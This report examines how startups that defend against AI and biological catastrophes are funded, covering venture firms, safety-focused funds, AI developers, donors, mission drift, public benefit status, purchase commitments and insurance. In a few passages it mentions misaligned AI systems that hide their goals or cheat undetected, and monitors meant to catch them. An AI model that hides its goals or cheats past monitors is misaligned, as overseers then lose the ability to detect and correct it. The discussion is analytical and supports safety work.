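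A programme could go further and choose at random among its borderline applicants. However, if help doubled the chance of raising money from 20% to 40%, a trial would need about 80 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Catalyze's 200 applicants were probably not all borderline, and no programme here could take 80 of them at once. But EF, Seldon, BlueDot and Catalyze could agree on a common set of questions, follow both accepted and rejected applicants for three years, and pool the results. They should also ask whether each company still works on the danger it was founded to reduce, since a programme's companies can raise a lot of money after they have stopped doing that work.

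## Who funds defensive companies and what the money favours

A founder who leaves one of these programmes with a first cheque will need several more, which may come from general venture capital firms, smaller funds with a safety mission, AI developers and their foundations, or donors. These funders want different things in return, so a company that suits one may have no chance with the others.

### General venture firms

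General venture firms have the most to invest. Crunchbase, which tracks startup funding, put worldwide startup investment at a record $510 billion for the first half of 2026, according to ChinaTechNews' *Venture Capital & Startup Funding Roundup, July 28, 2026* (2026). By late July, Crunchbase had also counted $855 million in more than 150 seed rounds for startups working on both AI and security, a record pace but an average of under $6 million per round. Twelve US companies each raised more than that total in a single round in the third quarter, so even the most popular kind of defensive company gets a tiny share of startup investment.

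AI security made up more than one in three US cybersecurity seed deals in the third quarter of 2026, according to a count by the investment firm DataTribe (Zorz, 2026, *AI security took more than one in three cybersecurity seed funding deals*). Cybersecurity seed deals overall fell slightly for the second quarter in a row, while seed deals across the wider market reached their highest level in about three years.

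Most of these AI security startups sell ways to secure AI agents, such as limits on what an agent can open or change. Companies want these products now. The venture firm Lightspeed surveyed 200 security chiefs at large companies, and 75% said they had experienced or suspected an AI-related security incident in the past year, according to Fortune (2025). Lightspeed has a financial interest in this market, and a suspicion is weak evidence that an incident occurred, but it may well be enough for a security chief to get a budget.

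Investors also expect more sales than they used to before they fund growth. A few years ago, a rule of thumb was that a startup could raise a Series A once it had about $1 million a year in recurring revenue (income from subscriptions and similar contracts). DataTribe now puts the figure for a strong Series A closer to $3 million. A security startup that charges each customer $100,000 a year can reach that with 30 customers, but a biodefence company waiting for its first human trial has nothing to sell. The number of Series A rounds has stayed roughly flat since early 2025 while seed rounds have increased, so more companies are competing for each Series A.

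Venture investors are willing to fund biology. Lazarus (2026) reports in *AI is reviving tech sectors that VCs had all but forgotten* that early-stage activity in biotech and cybersecurity picked up at the end of 2025, mostly because of startups built around AI. Investors will wait years for an ordinary drug because they can estimate how many people have the disease and what insurers will pay, but they can't estimate either for a drug against a virus that doesn't exist yet.

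### Funds with a safety mission

Some smaller funds specialise in companies that might make AI safer. Halcyon Futures combines a non-profit that makes grants with a venture fund, so it can support a project whether or not it becomes a company. Juniper Ventures looks for companies working on safe and secure AI, and has published a market report on tools for checking AI systems. Lionheart Ventures has a broader interest in guiding powerful new technologies. Geoff Ralston, a former president of Y Combinator, started the Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund in 2025. He offered startups $100,000 each at a valuation of up to $10 million, which would buy 1% of a company at the top of that range.

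These funds want a financial return as well as a safer world, but their size may influence what they back as much as their mission does. A 10% stake in a company that sells for $50 million returns only 5% of a $100 million fund, but half of a $10 million one. A small fund can therefore pursue modest successes that a large one would ignore, without accepting a lower return.

Small funds can't pay for much of a company's later funding rounds. The median US Series A round was $17.4 million in the first three quarters of 2026, up from $13.7 million in 2025. A company that starts with mission-driven investors will usually need general ones within a few years. In a discussion of *There should be more alignment driven startups*, an advocate of such companies agrees that they may end up optimising for what appeals to investors instead of for the most useful work, but argues that investors interested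 in AI safety will tend to think further ahead. This may be true of the first investor, but it is much less likely to be true of later lead investors.

### AI developers and their foundations

AI developers invest partly because their own products create the danger. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, described the investment in Valthos as part of an effort to build "countervailing technologies" against misuse of AI, according to GMX. OpenAI or its startup fund took part in two of the three best-known biodefence funding rounds, so a very young field depends on one backer with a conflict of interest.

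The OpenAI Foundation made no grants for what it calls AI resilience in 2025, but was expected to give about $250 million in 2026 for biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. Anthropic supports startups through the Anthology Fund, which it runs with the venture firm Menlo Ventures. The fund lists trust and safety tools among its five areas of interest.

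AI developers can move faster than governments, and they know which abilities are coming. They offer much of their support as credits for their own models, as with Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab. This favours companies whose work is mainly computing. A startup stockpiling millions of respirators would have little use for the credits.

### Donors

Donors can pay for work that will never have a customer. AI safety grants from the main funders came to about $550 million in 2025 and could reach about $1.8 billion in 2026.

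| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| Others | About $60 million | About $90 million |
| Total | About $550 million | About $1.8 billion |

These figures are rough because Longview's estimate for 2026 assumes that the second half of the year will match the first, and because some money is counted twice when funders give to each other. Most of the money goes to research, policy and training, and only a small part goes to companies.

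The total depends heavily on a few people. Coefficient Giving, whose money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, supplied over 70% of the 2025 figure. Its staff usually find projects through their own research, so founders can't rely on applying. A large donor can also suddenly stop giving. The FTX Future Fund gave about $32 million to AI safety projects in 2022, but its parent, a cryptocurrency exchange, collapsed after the fund had operated for about six months.

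Buterin's funds Balvi and Kanro have given out more than $400 million, over eight times what the three best-known biodefence companies raised in the rounds that made them known. In 2021 he also gave cryptocurrency nominally worth about $665 million to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI. His donations therefore support both parts of Bostrom's plan, which are to slow dangerous technology and to speed up protective technology. As a donor, he can also set conditions that would put off most venture investors, such as Balvi's open-source rule.

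### How biodefence compares with security

The three best-known rounds for companies defending against AI-enabled biological threats are Valthos's $30 million, Red Queen Bio's $15 million, and $3.3 million for DNA screening, according to Aclid's *Startup creates security and compliance automation platform* (2023). They total $48.3 million, about an eighteenth of the $855 million for AI and security.

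The ratio between the two totals changes a lot depending on what the comparison includes. Crunchbase counted one kind of round across a whole category of company over about seven months. The biodefence total covers more than two years but only the best-known rounds. Red Queen Bio has also raised more since its seed round.

| Comparison | Biodefence | AI and security | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three announced rounds | $48.3 million | $855 million | 1 to 18 |
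| With all $36 million that Red Queen Bio has raised | $69.3 million | $855 million | 1 to 12 |
| With RQ Bio's $115 million for a flu antibody as well | $184.3 million | $855 million | 1 to 5 |
| The second row per month (36 months against 7) | $1.9 million | $122 million | 1 to 63 |

The monthly comparison is the fairest on timing, but it still leaves out smaller biodefence companies. The row with RQ Bio shows how much the biodefence total depends on a single company that most people would call an ordinary drug developer. The security total also includes many products that have little to do with the dangers of AGI. AI security clearly gets several times as much venture money as biodefence, but the data are too rough to give a precise multiple.

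The three biodefence rounds averaged $16 million, almost three times the average for AI and security, so the few biodefence companies that investors do back can raise substantial sums. Scharfman and Strahle argue that the ways of reducing biological risk already exist but the field lacks teams to implement them. If they are right, some of the gap comes from a shortage of founders, which more venture money would not fix. But the two shortages are connected, because fewer people will start companies if they can't see who would buy their products.

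Private investors have also replaced only a small part of what governments used to pay. The US government's cancelled agreement with Moderna on pandemic flu vaccines was worth $766 million, 11 times the combined funding listed above for Valthos, Red Queen Bio and Aclid.

### Why so few people pay to prevent catastrophes

If a disease detection network cost $500 million a year and lowered the yearly chance of a $10 trillion pandemic from 1% to 0.9%, it would prevent an average of $10 billion of damage a year. That is 20 times its cost, so the world should clearly build it.

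A hotel chain that would suffer one ten-thousandth of the damage gains $1 million a year from the network on average, but it has little reason to help pay for it. If others build the network, the chain gains the same amount without paying. If they don't, $1 million a year is far too little to build it alone. Every other company is in the same position, and so are most people and many countries. Economists call this the free-rider problem. A company that buys security for its AI agents doesn't have this problem, because it would suffer most of the loss itself and so gets most of the benefit of preventing it.

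Timing makes things worse for venture investors, whose funds typically last about ten years. If a type of catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening in any year, there is an 82% chance (0.98^10) that none happens in that time, and the investors would have to sell a company whose product nobody had yet needed. If one did happen, governments would be under enormous pressure to hold down the price of the cure, so even the rare success might not pay for the failures.

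Founders respond by finding something to sell in an ordinary year. Red Queen Bio is starting with influenza, and Aclid sells to DNA manufacturers that already have orders to check. This is often the right decision, because a company with flu customers can keep a laboratory, staff and a factory contract ready for a worse virus. But a company that only ever works on flu antibodies is an ordinary drug company, and the less the everyday product has to do with a catastrophe, the less the company's growth protects the world.

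The same reasoning suggests that mission-driven funds and donors can do more in biodefence than in AI security. General investors would probably have backed most of the 150 AI security startups anyway. An extra $5 million would make little difference to that market, but in biodefence it would pay for a funding round larger than Aclid's.

### Companies or charities

Some people conclude that defensive organisations should be charities because customers are hard to find. Mawby and Landes, in *AI safety needs startups*, argue for more companies. Mawby is building one, and Landes works at BlueDot Impact.

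Their first argument is that companies have more capital available to them. They estimate that venture investors put about $190 billion into AI in 2025, and note that one AI startup, Flapping Airplanes, raised $180 million in a single round, about as much as some of the largest AI safety grantmakers give in a year. This argument has weakened quickly. If donors do give $1.8 billion in 2026, that will exceed the roughly $1.5 billion that AI and security startups would raise in seed rounds over the whole year at their pace up to July. A company rejected by one investor can still try a hundred others, while a charity has only a few large donors to ask.

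Their argument about distribution is better. Card fraud prevention works better if the shop's terminal, the payment processor, the card network and the banks can each stop a payment. A request to an AI application likewise passes through several companies' software before and after it reaches the model. Startups can build a check into each step and sell it to the company responsible, whereas a researcher who publishes the same idea has to hope that somebody adopts it.

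Mawby and Landes also value revenue as a test. A research group can work on the wrong problem for years if it keeps persuading grantmakers, but a company soon finds out if nobody wants its product. This is an advantage, though customers can judge only what they notice. A bank will complain within days about a monitor that raises too many false alarms, but it may never learn that the same monitor would miss an AI system hiding its goals. Mawby and Landes cite Volvo as a company that used its position for safety. It gave away its patent on the three-point seat belt and, by their figure, saved about a million lives. Volvo could reach so many drivers because it made cars, but it did the most good by giving up the profit from its patent.

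*The case for AGI safety products* is more cautious. This personal post by a member of Apollo Research, written while the evaluator was becoming a public benefit corporation, argues that some products can both improve safety and make money. It suggests that the market for them could be huge, since computer security accounts for about 5 to 10% of all spending on information technology. It also argues that safety research will soon need a lot of computing power. An organisation that has automated its tests might usefully spend $10 million to $100 million on them in 2026 or 2027, and venture investors can often provide such sums faster than donors.

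According to the post, all of this depends on whether the lessons from today's products transfer to AGI. Access controls are a good example. Companies buy them to stop thieves and dishonest employees, and the same controls would restrict a misaligned AI system. Monitoring AI agents may be another, since a method that reliably catches one kind of bad behaviour could be adapted to catch others. The author thinks this is the most promising product but says nobody has yet verified it in practice. The author would prefer charities or governments for theoretical research and most AI governance work, because there is no product to improve and pressure to find one would get in the way.

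BlueDot Impact, which prefers non-profits for many projects, is closer to this view than to its colleague's enthusiasm. It tells founders that the incentives for impact and for growing a business line up well "in rare cases". The two positions are compatible, since BlueDot says it has trained more than 10,000 people, and if 1% of them found such a case, they could start a hundred companies.

### How companies drift

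People who distrust safety companies mostly fear that the companies will start with good intentions but drift into other work. The Apollo post calls this "getting pulled sideways" and describes several ways it could happen. A company that sells safety tests to AI laboratories might find that they pay more for tests and training environments that make models more capable, and gradually move its staff to those. A monitoring company's customers might want to use its monitor to measure performance. A third company might find too few laboratories to support it and turn to ordinary businesses, whose problems have little to do with AGI.

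These founders can drift away from safety without deciding to abandon it. The author worries about motivated reasoning, because founders can nearly always argue that the profitable choice will help safety in the long run. For example, more revenue can pay for more safety research, and building a monitor for a dull problem can teach engineers how to build one for a dangerous problem. Both claims are sometimes true, so they are hard to reject when they are false.

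A commenter on the post thinks founders should worry less. The commenter argues that good founders often change direction several times before they find something people want, and that a company that succeeds with an imperfect product can return a year later with more money and a large team to build a safer one. Startups do often succeed this way, but by then the company has investors and employees who joined it for the first product. If the founders expect AGI within three years, a year spent on the first product also uses up much of the time they have left.

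Others doubt that a company helps much even if it keeps to its original mission. *What Makes an AI Startup "Net Positive" for Safety?* lists objections that founders hear, including that a company selling evaluations does work the laboratories should do themselves and makes them look safer than they are.

The evidence on drift is thin. A sceptical reader of Mawby and Landes's essay says that AI safety companies have "a very bad track record". The reply is that Anthropic is the strongest example of a safety company that now pushes AI forward, but that it has also used its position to argue against mass surveillance and for limits on autonomous weapons, and that there are too few other examples to call it a pattern. OpenAI, the other obvious case, changed despite starting as a non-profit in 2015, and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. An organisation that needs billions of dollars for computing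 will be drawn towards whoever can provide the money, whatever its legal form.

Charities drift from their missions too, but they usually do less harm to others than companies do, because companies can grow much larger. Researchers may choose topics that please a grantmaker or a conference, and nobody notices because there is no drop in sales to reveal it.

The Apollo post suggests letting founders delay the choice between a company and a charity. A funder would pay for six months of exploration, and the money would become an investment if the founders started a company or a donation if they started a charity. Founders would then have no reason to choose a company just because an investor offered money first. An organisation like Halcyon, which has both a grant programme and a venture fund, is well placed to offer this arrangement.

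### What public benefit status can do

Founders who choose to form a company often register it as a public benefit corporation, as Goodfire, Red Queen Bio and Apollo Research have done. The status allows directors to turn down lucrative work but doesn't require them to.

In Delaware, holders of a majority of the shares can also normally vote to drop a company's public benefit corporation status, and founders tend to lose their majority as they raise money. If two founders sell 10% of their company to an accelerator, 20% to seed investors, 20% in a Series A and 15% in the next round, they keep 49% (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.85), before giving any shares to employees. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, registered as a public benefit corporation in 2023 and gave up the status the following year.

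In a stronger version, the founders could give an independent trust the right to appoint some of the directors, as Anthropic has, or a veto over any change to the company's purpose. They should do this at the seed round, when they can still choose their investors. By the Series B, a new investor may refuse to invest unless the veto is removed. Even a good trust can only resist pressure to drop unprofitable work, and the company will still close if it runs out of money.

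### Creating customers

Remedies that give protective work a paying customer address the underlying problem better, because a company is much less likely to drift away from work that earns money. An advance purchase commitment provides that customer directly, since governments or donors promise to buy a product before it exists.

The promised sum has to be large enough to cover failed attempts. To break even on average, a startup that must spend $200 million for a 20% chance of a working countermeasure needs the prospect of at least $1 billion in profit if it succeeds (0.2 × $1 billion = $200 million). A fund that offers $100 million will not persuade a sensible investor to back that startup.

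The best-known precedent is a 2007 pledge by donors of $1.5 billion to help buy vaccines for poor countries against pneumococcal disease, which causes pneumonia and meningitis. Manufacturers went on to supply enough for well over a hundred million children. This is encouraging, but biodefence is harder. Pneumococcal disease was already killing children every year, and the first suppliers had vaccines well advanced in development, so the pledge mainly gave them a reason to expand production. Because nobody can specify a vaccine against an unknown virus, buyers could instead pay for a demonstrated ability to develop one. For example, they could give a company a harmless test pathogen without warning and pay according to how many days it takes to produce a candidate vaccine. AI developers could do something similar for safety tools by promising to buy the first monitor that catches a stated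 share of hidden cheating in an independent test.

A commitment also has to outlast changes of government, and biodefence companies have reason to doubt that it will. Donors could put the money in a separate account at the start. This would be expensive, since the money might sit there for years, but a company could then borrow against it.

Liability indirectly creates customers for defensive companies. An AI developer with a 1% yearly chance of losing a $1 billion lawsuit would lose $10 million a year on average, so it should be willing to pay up to $5 million a year for a product that halves the risk. This incentive works well for accidents the developer could afford to pay for, but it is too weak for the worst ones. If a developer with $100 billion in assets has a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster, the average damage is $10 billion a year, but the developer would pay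 at most $100 million of that. It therefore has about 1% of the incentive it should have, even if the courts work perfectly.

Insurance can turn liability into day-to-day pressure to prevent accidents. An insurer that has to pay for accidents will charge careless customers more, and may refuse to cover them until they install specific protections. American fire insurers backed the laboratory, now called UL, that has tested electrical products since the 1890s. The AI Underwriting Company is trying something similar for AI by combining safety standards with insurance. If its standards required good monitoring of AI agents, every company that wanted cover would become a customer for the startups that sell monitoring tools.

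Insurers rely on their customers' accidents happening at different times. An insurer with 1,000 customers, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $10 million loss, can expect about ten claims a year, or $100 million. If all 1,000 customers use the same AI model and it fails for all of them on the same day, the claims come to $10 billion. Insurers usually exclude such risks or cap what they will pay, which leaves out the disasters that defensive accelerationists care about most.

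The way the United States insures nuclear power is a partial solution. Each plant has to buy private insurance, and if an accident costs more than that insurance covers, all the reactor operators have to contribute to a shared pool of roughly $16 billion. Neither this pool nor a version for AI would cover the worst disasters, but the AI version would give each large developer a financial reason to care whether its competitors had bought adequate defences, because it would have to help pay for their accidents.
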